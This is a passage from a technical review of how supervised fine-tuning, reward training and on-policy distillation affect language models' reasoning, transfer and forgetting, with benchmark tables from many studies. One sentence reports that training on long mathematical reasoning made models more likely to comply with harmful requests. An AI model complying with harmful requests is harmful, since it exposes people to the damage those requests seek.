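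The human solutions were typically short, and some skipped steps. Training on them cut the coding score by 17 points and did not improve performance in mathematics, whereas training on short solutions by Qwen3-32B to the same problems improved every score in the table. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to quality. Authorship may also matter, since another Qwen model's wording is probably closer to a Qwen base model's own. The result is consistent with s1's success using many incorrect solutions, because those still contained full chains of reasoning. For models that handle both images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes part of SFT's disadvantage to the data and proposes filtering the demonstrations to reduce it.

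Adding reasoning to demonstrations doesn't help with every task. In *Reasoning Before Translation*, An, Jungo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 4 to 12 billion parameters to translate Swiss legal texts. Demonstrations that included DeepSeek-R1's reasoning were not consistently better than demonstrations with only the translations, and reward training on the same data beat both. This suggests that written reasoning matters most for problems that take some searching, but the study tested only translation, so it doesn't show which method transfers best.

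In Ren and colleagues' experiments, training on long mathematical reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### Why weaker models copy only the length

The strength of the base model mattered as much as the data. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen3 base model on the same mathematics demonstrations, which contained long reasoning. The table shows scores in percent before training and after eight passes through the demonstrations.

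| Parameters | AIME 2024 | Coding | Science | Tokens per science answer, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5.7 → 5.0 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 28,200 |
| 4 billion | 11.0 → 30.7 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 18,800 |
| 8 billion | 12.0 → 47.7 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 14,000 |
| 14 billion | 14.7 → 66.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 9,000 |

The smallest model learned to write at length but not to use the extra text. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model checked each candidate, confirmed the result another way and stopped. The small model scored 9.4% on the science test, where guessing among the four options would score 25%, which suggests that most of its answers never reached a conclusion. It was still in the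 phase that the largest model had begun to leave during its first pass.

Ren and colleagues also compared how well the smallest and largest models predicted 11 of the training solutions. The largest model gave a higher probability than the smallest to 89% of the tokens. The words for which its probability was most often much higher included "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark points where the reasoning reaches a conclusion or changes direction. These words are common in such solutions, so the count alone is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what happened in the number theory problem. A small model may learn how to do the next calculation without learning when to abandon an approach.

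For the smallest model, shorter demonstrations worked better. After training on the solutions with the reasoning removed, it scored 27.1% on the science test. That is about what guessing would achieve, but it means the model was usually finishing its answers. Long reasoning still helped it in some ways, including raising its score from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

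A model's size only roughly predicts its strength. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than any of these Qwen models but was weaker at mathematics, and training on Countdown barely raised its AIME score, from 1.7% to 2.3%. Recovery also varied between model families. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B improved from 7.8% to 43.8% in coding after the mathematics training, but its instruction-following score fell from 55.2% to 42.3%.

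### Comparing features inside the models

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked inside two models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, for the source of reward training's advantage. They trained one copy of each model with SFT and another with rewards, using the same data. Both methods raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500, from 40.0% to 69.2% with SFT and to 71.4% with rewards. But on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its score fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT and only to 76.1% after reward training.

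Whereas Chopra's dictionary of features came from the original model alone, Shi and colleagues used a sparse crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several models at once. Each feature has a separate set of output weights for each model, and the total size of those weights, w, indicates how much the feature contributes to that model's activations. For a base model and a tuned copy, they calculated

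specificity = w(tuned) / [w(base) + w(tuned)]

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the tuned copy. Most features were close to 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT quickly introduced many features specific to the tuned copy, and these then stabilized, whereas reward training made smaller changes throughout training.

To find the features behind transfer, the team collected questions that the base model got wrong and the reward-trained copy got right. They kept only the features that were more active in the reward-trained copy on these questions in every task. Switching these features off made the reward-trained copy perform much worse, and amplifying them in the base model improved its answers, even on tasks they had not used to choose the features. Reward training therefore seems to transfer partly by strengthening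 features the base model already has, which fits the elicitation view.

This doesn't show that SFT works differently when it transfers well. Shi and colleagues chose the features by comparing reward-trained copies with base models, and did not look for features behind questions that only the SFT copy got right. Their models were also fairly small, and Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long reasoning transferred less well in smaller models. Ren and colleagues have published intermediate versions of their models, so researchers could check whether the same features strengthen during the recovery after the dip.

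### A matched test of the original claim

The original claim still holds for the case Chu and colleagues studied, where a model is trained on short demonstrations that all follow one rule and then tested on a different rule. It is wrong as a general claim about SFT, because a strong base model can carry a method from demonstrations in one subject to problems in another, given good examples and enough training.

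It is less clear whether reward training transfers better than SFT done well. Ren and colleagues ran both on the same problems with the same number of updates, and SFT scored much higher, with 66.0% on AIME against 19.7% for the better reward-trained version, and 55.1% in coding against 44.0%. But Huan and colleagues' reward training took the same base model to 55.7% on AIME in only 140 steps, so Ren and colleagues' version was probably far from the best possible. Ren and colleagues also caution against ranking the methods in general, because they didn't match the total computation. In addition, SFT learned from a stronger model's complete solutions, while reward training had only a score for each attempt.

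Researchers could settle much of this by returning to the card game. They would train copies of one strong base model on hands in which face cards count as 10. One copy would learn from equations alone, one from a teacher's full written reasoning, and one from rewards, with room to reason before it answers. The researchers would track each copy well past any early dip and compare the copies at points where they were equally good under the old rule. They would test them under the new rule and on unrelated problems, giving each copy the same number of attempts per hand and counting unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

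If the copy trained on full reasoning adapted to the new rule as well as the reward-trained copy did, Chu and colleagues' result would be due to their demonstrations. If it kept counting kings as 10, SFT would be the more likely cause, though the teacher's text could still be responsible. To check, the researchers would also need to fine-tune a copy on correct solutions written by the reward-trained model. That copy would learn by SFT from the kind of text that reward training had reinforced, so any remaining gap between it and the reward-trained copy would be hard to attribute to the teacher's text.

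## Imitating text the model did not write itself

Reward training differs from SFT in two ways. It scores answers instead of training the model to copy them, and the model writes those answers itself. Some of the advantages researchers credit to rewards may therefore come from training on the model's own text. If so, imitation that used the model's own text should have those advantages too.

### How small errors add up

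In SFT, the model predicts each token of a demonstration from the correct tokens before it. When it generates a response, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to the demonstrators' text.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of straying at each token and never gets back on course. The chance that it stays on course for 1,000 tokens is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses the same reasoning to add up the damage. If ε is the chance of a first error at each step and T is the number of steps, then

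expected steps off course = Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)ᵀ⁻¹ ≤ T²ε

The sum is about 5 bad tokens for a 100-token answer and 368 for a 1,000-token answer, so an answer ten times as long contains about 75 times as many.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to reduce errors in software that learns to act by copying an expert. The learner acts, the expert labels every situation it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on these labels along with the earlier ones. Over T steps, the learner's total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and a u of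 5, this bound is 5, while the older bound, T²ε, is 1,000, which allows every step to be wrong. They tested the method on a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover from the model's mistakes. If it can't, u grows with T and the bound is quadratic again. A model that reasons before answering can correct a wrong step, but only until it submits its answer.

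### Why the worst case may not apply

The quadratic bound comes from counting wrong steps, but SFT minimises log loss. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that with log loss, error grows at most linearly with length, even without corrections from the expert. This result requires that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the learner can represent the expert exactly.

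SFT lowers KL(D ‖ p), the divergence between the demonstrators' distribution over whole answers and the model's. If that divergence is very small, the model's own answers look almost exactly like the demonstrations, so there is little mismatch between the text it trained on and the text it generates. But a small student usually can't represent a much larger teacher exactly. Errors can also still grow quadratically with answer length when experts vary their answers, unless mistakes are recoverable.

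Language models also seem to recover from some of their own mistakes. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a model trained on Wikipedia either real text or its own text to continue. It did about equally well with both. The ratio between the two quality scores, which were based on word sequences shared with real articles, stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 as the opening grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Even after real text with its words shuffled, the model soon wrote fairly normal sentences. However, these were short passages of open-ended prose, where a mistake merely leads to a different article, whereas in algebra one wrong sign can make everything after it wrong.

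Long reasoning provides better evidence. If a model had a 0.1% chance at each token of going permanently off course, only about one answer in 6,600 would stay on course for 8,793 tokens, the average that DeepSeek's R1 used per competition problem. Yet models fine-tuned on R1's reasoning solved most AIME problems, so they must go off course far less often or be able to recover. Text from another model can teach recovery. Ren and colleagues' largest model learned from SFT alone to correct an error of its own, although their smallest only repeated its checks.

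### On-policy distillation, step by step

On-policy distillation is imitation without the mismatch, which makes it the most useful comparison. In the version that Thinking Machines describes, each round of training has four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability it would have given each token, based on what the student had written up to that point.
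3. Each token gets a score, log p(teacher) − log p(student).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the score is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.60 and the teacher would have given it 0.90, the score is +0.4. The average of these scores over the student's own text is the negative of the reverse divergence between student and teacher. Other versions use a different divergence. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines the method for any divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities.

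Thinking Machines illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated it as an arithmetic problem and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the reasoning before it. A right-or-wrong reward would have penalised the whole response without showing where the mistake was.

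*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls this token-by-token form of the method "myopic", because it matches the teacher separately at each token and ignores how a token affects later ones. Scoring whole answers by the same log-ratio would turn the method into a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward comes from the teacher's probabilities.

Even then, the training signal would come from imitation, since nobody checks whether an answer is right or asks which answer people prefer. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) reports that a Qwen3.5 student learned to produce shorter reasoning, like its teacher's, without any task reward, and maintained its performance.

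### Gains and costs

Thinking Machines reproduces a comparison from Alibaba's report on Qwen3, in which reward training and on-policy distillation each followed SFT on a teacher's answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Followed by reward training | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

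Imitation thus beat reward training at a tenth of the cost, although the GPU hours leave out the training of the teacher.

Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 answers from a teacher model, raising its AIME score to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts, then raised the score to 70%. Extending the trend from the first stage, Thinking Machines estimates that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. SFT would then take 9 to 30 times as much compute as on-policy distillation, with the higher figure applying when the teacher's answers don't already exist. These savings are uncertain because the trend may not continue that far.

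Another experiment helps explain why reward training needs so much more compute. Thinking Machines trained a base model with rewards for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, using 50 to 100 times less compute. Thinking Machines concludes that most of the compute in reward training goes to searching for good strategies. Once those strategies have been found, another model can learn them quickly by imitation.

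This makes the method attractive for combining models. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* used a single teacher in 2023. Developers have since moved to using a specialist teacher for each field, and Lambert lists OpenAI's latest GPT models among those trained this way.

### A model as its own teacher

On-policy self-distillation can be used when no stronger teacher is available. One copy of a model sees extra information, such as the solution to a problem, and scores the answers of another copy that sees only the question. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that the method made five Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models worse on long reasoning traces.

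The students avoided exposure bias by training on their own text, but that isn't enough if the teacher's advice is bad. One plausible cause of bad advice is that a teacher who can see the solution has little need to explore or check, while the student still needs to do both. Leo Gao's argument about made-up facts is similar, because it also involves a learner copying someone who knows something it doesn't.

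### Forgetting, and whose text prevents it

Training on a new task can damage a model's other abilities. *Retaining by Doing* compared this damage across three training methods. The SFT models learned to imitate correct answers from a larger Llama model. The other models learned through GRPO or an older method, REINFORCE, from their own answers, which scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With these scores, REINFORCE amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers generated at every step. The table shows the change on the new task, in percentage points, followed by the average change on other tasks.

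| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
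| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

On average, SFT gained 18 points on the new task and lost 25 elsewhere. GRPO gained 25 and lost less than 1, while REINFORCE lost less than 2 but gained only 10. Training on the model's own text therefore prevented nearly all the forgetting. GRPO's penalty for departing from the reference model mostly made no difference.

The text also has to be recent. The team tried SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began, and two small models still lost between 3 and 35 points on other tasks. When the models instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing and learned the new task at least about as well as with ordinary SFT. Thinking Machines found that even SFT on Qwen3-32B's own unfiltered answers made it worse at following instructions. The company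 suggests that random variation between batches shifts the model slightly, after which the stored answers no longer match what the model would write.

*Retaining by Doing* explains the result with bell curves. If a single curve represents the model, covering a new peak means moving away from the old one, and the model forgets slightly less with SFT than with reward training. If the model already has separate peaks for old and new tasks, reward training can move the new peak without changing the old one, while SFT takes probability from the old peak to cover the new target. Real language models presumably resemble the second case. When the new target was far enough away, the model began to forget with reward training too.

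Some of what looks like forgetting after SFT may be the model applying what it learned to the wrong tasks. After SFT on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the Llama model's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 41.6% to zero, probably because it had started treating every request as an arithmetic puzzle. With reward training instead, the win rate was 42.0%.

Lost behaviour can also be restored with little compute. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with general chat, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation on chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, brought instruction following back to 83%, while the score on company questions rose to 41%.

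### How far the model has to move

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task from the original model's. They tested this with a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, and measured how well it still recognised clothing.

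If a network is given a 4, it might assign a probability of 60% to the label "4", 20% to "2" and 20% to "7", where "4" and "2" both count as correct. The nearest distribution with no wrong answers drops "7" and rescales the other two to 75% and 25%. Its divergence from the original, KL(new ‖ original), is 0.22. Demonstrations that always label a 4 as "2" are also fully correct, but matching them requires a divergence of 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reward training with right-or-wrong scores converges to the nearest fully correct solution the model can represent. SFT trains the model to match the demonstrations, even when another correct solution is closer to the original model.

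SFT on demonstrations built from the correct distribution nearest to the model's own caused less forgetting than reward training did. SFT on answers from a reward-trained model matched reward training's balance between learning and forgetting. Text from elsewhere is therefore not harmful in itself, provided it stays close to what the model might have written.

In a test on science questions, the protection against forgetting came from training on the model's own text rather than from negative examples. Training on only the correct answers among the model's own samples behaved much like GRPO. A method that used other models' text, including wrong answers to avoid, behaved much like SFT.

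The distance rule is less reliable for language models than for the small network. Divergence from the original model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for the digit task, but 71% for language models. Lambert recommends the measure as a practical way to estimate forgetting but cites the 96% figure, which overstates its reliability for language models. In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, which means a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation, and some models that diverged less forgot more.

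### Less forgetting with ordinary demonstrations

If the distance matters, developers could limit it and keep their demonstrations. One option is to use a smaller learning rate, which *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found can substantially reduce the damage. In *Retaining by Doing*, however, a smaller learning rate also made SFT learn the new task less well. Another option, used in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), is to reduce the updates from demonstrated tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions. This method matched ordinary SFT on the new tasks and preserved more general ability.

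Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient LLMs*, keep the model close to its base only at a coarse level. Their method, Ambient SFT, adds a term to the usual loss:

loss = SFT loss + λ × KL(base at temperature T ‖ model at temperature T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. When T is 1, the term penalizes any difference between the model's probabilities and its base model's. As T grows, the term shrinks toward zero, leaving ordinary SFT.

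Suppose the base model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The table shows the penalty for two changes at T = 1 and at T = 2.5, the value the team used for most of its post-training experiments.

| Probabilities after fine-tuning | Penalty, T = 1 | Penalty, T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 39%, 1% | 0.233 | 0.056 |
| 90%, 9.99%, 0.01% | 0.037 | 0.103 |

Flattening makes it easier to change the balance between the most likely tokens and harder to lose a rare one. The model can therefore learn new behaviour while keeping the unusual options that small datasets tend to erase.

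The team fine-tuned Qwen3 base models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 21,000 examples of assistant answers. Ambient SFT's average score across eight tests was 8.0% to 20.3% higher, in relative terms, than that of ordinary SFT.

| Test | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Ambient SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 48.5 | 38.7 | 53.5 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 93.1 | 82.5 | 91.5 |
| Factual knowledge (TriviaQA) | 70.7 | 65.2 | 69.2 |
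| Following instructions (IFEval) | 56.2 | 77.1 | 71.7 |

Much of Ambient SFT's advantage over ordinary SFT comes from avoiding damage to the base model. By the same average, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 10.2% higher with Ambient SFT than with ordinary SFT, but the base model was 9.1% ahead of ordinary SFT before any fine-tuning. Ambient SFT improved instruction following, the main purpose of this training, less than ordinary SFT did in all but the largest model. Setting a separate temperature for each data source raised the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score to 78.6, slightly above ordinary SFT.

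With ordinary SFT, developers also have to choose when to stop training. When the team trained on ten times as many examples, going from two passes to six raised the IFEval score from 71.0 to 80.8 but lowered the MATH score from 37.3 to 30.0. With Ambient SFT, the IFEval score rose from 63.8 to 73.4, and the other scores changed by no more than about two points.

For long reasoning, Ambient SFT's average gain over ordinary SFT was only 3.5%, and matching the base model at a temperature of 1 made the results 7.3% worse than ordinary SFT. A base model that doesn't reason at length is probably a poor guide to the details of reasoning. Ambient SFT takes only about 1.1 times as long as ordinary SFT for the same number of steps, and the model doesn't have to write any answers during training. Daras and colleagues didn't compare it with reward training or on-policy distillation, so we don't know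 how much of those methods' protection against forgetting it provides.

### What is left of reward training's lead

SFT on correct answers that the model recently wrote preserves old abilities almost as well as reward training does, but reward training still has some lead in learning new tasks. On Countdown, GRPO improved the Llama model by 60 points and REINFORCE improved it by 8, though both used the model's own text. With REINFORCE, the model learns nothing from wrong answers, and it may produce too few correct ones on a hard task. A single round of SFT on correct answers also has little effect. RRV, Dineen and colleagues found in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) that it raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on six mathematics tests from 11.1% to 13.0%.

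Imitating a good teacher can make up the difference, as the Qwen3 results show. But comparisons between on-policy distillation and SFT usually vary more than the source of the text. In on-policy distillation, the student also learns from a score based on the teacher's probabilities instead of from a token to copy, and it usually minimizes reverse KL divergence instead of forward KL.

Researchers could separate these effects by training several copies of one base model with the same teacher and prompts, changing one more thing in each copy. The first would get ordinary SFT on the teacher's answers. The second would learn from the teacher's full probabilities for each token instead of only the token the teacher chose. The third would also switch to answers written by the student, and the fourth would also reverse the direction of the divergence. Researchers would then compare these copies with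 a reward-trained one at equal scores on the new task, measuring what each had forgotten and inserting errors into half-finished solutions to see which recovered. If most of the improvement came with the switch to the student's answers, SFT's main weakness would be training on text the model did not write. If it came with the full probabilities, developers could get most of the benefit from the teacher's existing answers, without having the student write anything during training.

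## Whether training with rewards goes beyond the base model

Reward training reinforces answers that the model wrote. That could make it more limited than SFT, which can copy answers from someone else. But each update changes what the model tries next, so thousands of updates might lead it to solutions the base model would never have found. Researchers usually test this by comparing pass@k before and after training, with k in the tens or hundreds.

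### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with reward-trained copies in mathematics, coding and problems with images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and copies trained with rewards alone. The reward-trained copies did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, where a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256)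 kept falling.

Reward training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model succeeds on 30% of its attempts at half the problems and 2% of its attempts at the other half, for a pass@1 of 16%. If reward training raises the 30% to 90% but lowers the 2% to 0.05%, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 drops from 99.7% to 56%.

The trained copies also seemed to rely on solutions the base models could already produce. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained copy solved. The base model also gave the trained copy's solutions high probabilities, much like those of its own more typical answers, though this check covered only two problems. Sampling more randomly from the trained copy, to match the variety of the base model's answers, did not close the gap at large k.

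Reward training didn't bring out everything the base model could do, either. Yue and colleagues tried six reward-training algorithms, and each produced a model whose pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

By contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which was fine-tuned on reasoning text from the stronger model R1, scored well above its base model at every k on the pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues conclude that SFT on a stronger model's text can introduce new ways of reasoning, whereas current reward training mostly makes existing ones more reliable. They compared models that other teams had released, so the models differed in amount of training as well as method. They also left open whether a model given much longer reward training would overtake its base model.

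### When many attempts mislead

A high pass@k doesn't always mean that a model can solve the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average. Its pass@256 would be 23% and its pass@1,024 would be 64%. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing gives a pass@10 of 99.9%. Guessing also favours whichever model varies its answers more, which is usually the base model.

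To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them on problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained copy for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. The base models also overtook the trained copies in coding, where an answer has to pass a set of tests and a guess almost never does. Guessing therefore can't explain the whole result, although the hand-checked AIME sample is tiny.

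### Two opening tokens

If the base model can already solve the problems, getting it to do so may take less compute than sampling hundreds of answers. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of the answer and let the base model write the rest. They listed 20 openings that the model was already fairly likely to use and picked the one that made its sampled answers agree most often. They used 100 practice problems to list the openings and 30 to choose among them, and didn't need the correct answers to any of them.

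For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a copy trained with rewards. For Qwen3-14B, an opening that began with "Alright" raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the same as its reward-trained copy.

The opening lengthened Olmo's answers from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but length alone doesn't explain the improvement. Some other openings led to answers twice as long but lower accuracy than no fixed opening. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave about 70% accuracy, while inserting it later gave 23% to 30%, below the 38% that the model scored without it in that experiment.

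Reward training favoured the same openings, raising the probability of Olmo's from 0.14 to 0.65 and that of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. When the base and trained models were given the same text, their next-token probabilities differed most in the first two positions and only slightly after that. The Olmo base model reached the trained model's accuracy when it continued an opening written by the trained model, so reward training in these runs mostly taught the model how to begin its responses.

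### Demonstrations inside the base model

"Okay" works because of Olmo's training data, which its developers have published. In the mid-training stage, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions generated by other models. These traces are effectively demonstrations, since mid-training uses nearly the same loss as SFT. Olmo-3-7B had therefore trained on many demonstrations of long reasoning before it counted as a base model, and starting an answer with "Okay" made another such trace the likely continuation.

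To test this explanation, Wang, Dravid and colleagues went back to an earlier version of Olmo, replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of mid-training data and ran that stage again. With "Chicken" as the fixed opening, the new model scored 37.2% on MATH-500. A model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4% with the same opening, and in one case invented a problem about chicken nuggets instead of solving the one in the prompt. (Scores were lower overall because the released model had ten times as much mid-training.)

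In a further edit, they put "Okay" in front of short questions. Opening with "Okay" then led the model to write a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. They also created a new instruction by replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data. The prompt "Think duck duck goose" then gave 17% accuracy, up from 6% without the edit, and worked about as well as "Think step by step".

These results make it harder to separate pretraining from training on demonstrations, a distinction the superficial alignment hypothesis depends on. If pretraining includes worked solutions, an ability can come from demonstrations and still count as something the base model already had. A recent base model's ability to reason at length therefore doesn't show that it learned to do so by predicting ordinary web pages. It is also hard to measure what SFT on the same traces would have added in an experiment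 that starts from such a model, because the model has already had much of that training.

Demonstrations may not explain the whole effect. Opening with "Okay" had already improved Olmo's accuracy somewhat before mid-training, and it kept working when the team only removed the word from that stage's data. Hewitt and colleagues also found that OLMo-7B could link instructions to suitable answers, even though its developers had not deliberately included instruction data. The team that tested "Okay" found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, which fits the idea that such openings depend on the training data. Most other base models in this debate are Qwen models, and Alibaba has not published their training data, so outside researchers can't count the demonstrations in it.

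### Choices after the opening

The opening explained much less on one set of hard problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward-trained copy on 120 AIME problems. They had the base model write each answer, but used the trained copy's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The table gives the results in percent.

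| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| The same, with its own preferred token at disagreements | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Base model with the trained copy's token at disagreements | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Reward-trained copy | 19.3 | 40.0 |

The opening word recovered 35% of the improvement in pass@1, and the borrowed tokens recovered 90.5%. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words rather than signs of reflection such as "Wait". Simple rules couldn't replace the borrowed tokens. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at positions where the trained copy often wrote it lowered pass@1 to 4.5%, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well.

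Harder problems can't be the only reason the two studies differ, because Wang, Dravid and colleagues' opening also brought Qwen3-14B up to the level of its trained copy on AIME. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model, trained it for longer and on different problems, and cut off answers at about a quarter of the length. Any of these differences might make later choices matter more.

At 256 attempts, the base model and the trained copy scored about the same (61.6% and 61.4%), much as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the mixture of the two reached 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained copy, though not quite over the base model. The trained copy had learned useful choices that its own pass@256 didn't reveal, because it had also become less varied. Its 16 answers to the same problem had an average of 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

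Some of the apparent improvement from reward training comes from learning to format answers rather than from better reasoning. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics. Their strict grade required a correct answer in the prescribed format, while their lenient grade ignored the format. Early training raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% but changed the lenient score much less. The features that grew stronger inside the model mostly marked step breaks, arithmetic signs and the edges of formulas. Adding those features to the starting model's activations raised its strict score to 19.2% without any reward training.

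They also looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a related model failed before reward training but solved afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But it was already right on 23.5% of single attempts at these problems, so they were a poor test of whether reward training adds a new ability.

Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, raising the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%. This suggests a real improvement in mathematics, which Du and colleagues call modest. It doesn't show that the model could solve problems previously out of its reach.

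### Combining known skills

Ordinary mathematics problems are a poor test of whether reward training creates abilities, since the base model's training data may have included similar problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, therefore invented functions that transform strings of characters. They first taught a model what each function does, then trained it with rewards on problems that applied one function to the result of another.

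The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including ones with more functions than any in its reward training. The ability also carried over to a different task, for which the model had learned only the separate skills. Training it to predict the next token on the same data had none of these effects. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reward training can teach a model to combine old skills into a new one.

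Part of the explanation may be that improvements on individual steps multiply. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of attempts. If reward training raises the rate for each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 16.8% of the time. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with four algebraic systems, including one based on the Rubik's Cube. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. The success rate on whole chains correlated with the product of the success rates on the steps, with coefficients of 0.69 to 0.96.

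They describe the result as a new capability, but whether it counts as one depends on how many attempts the base model gets. They treat a problem as out of reach when the model fails 128 times in a row, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%. A model with a success rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. The same change can therefore look like a new ability when 128 attempts are allowed and like greater reliability when 1,000 are. Either way, the improvement is large for a user who makes one attempt.

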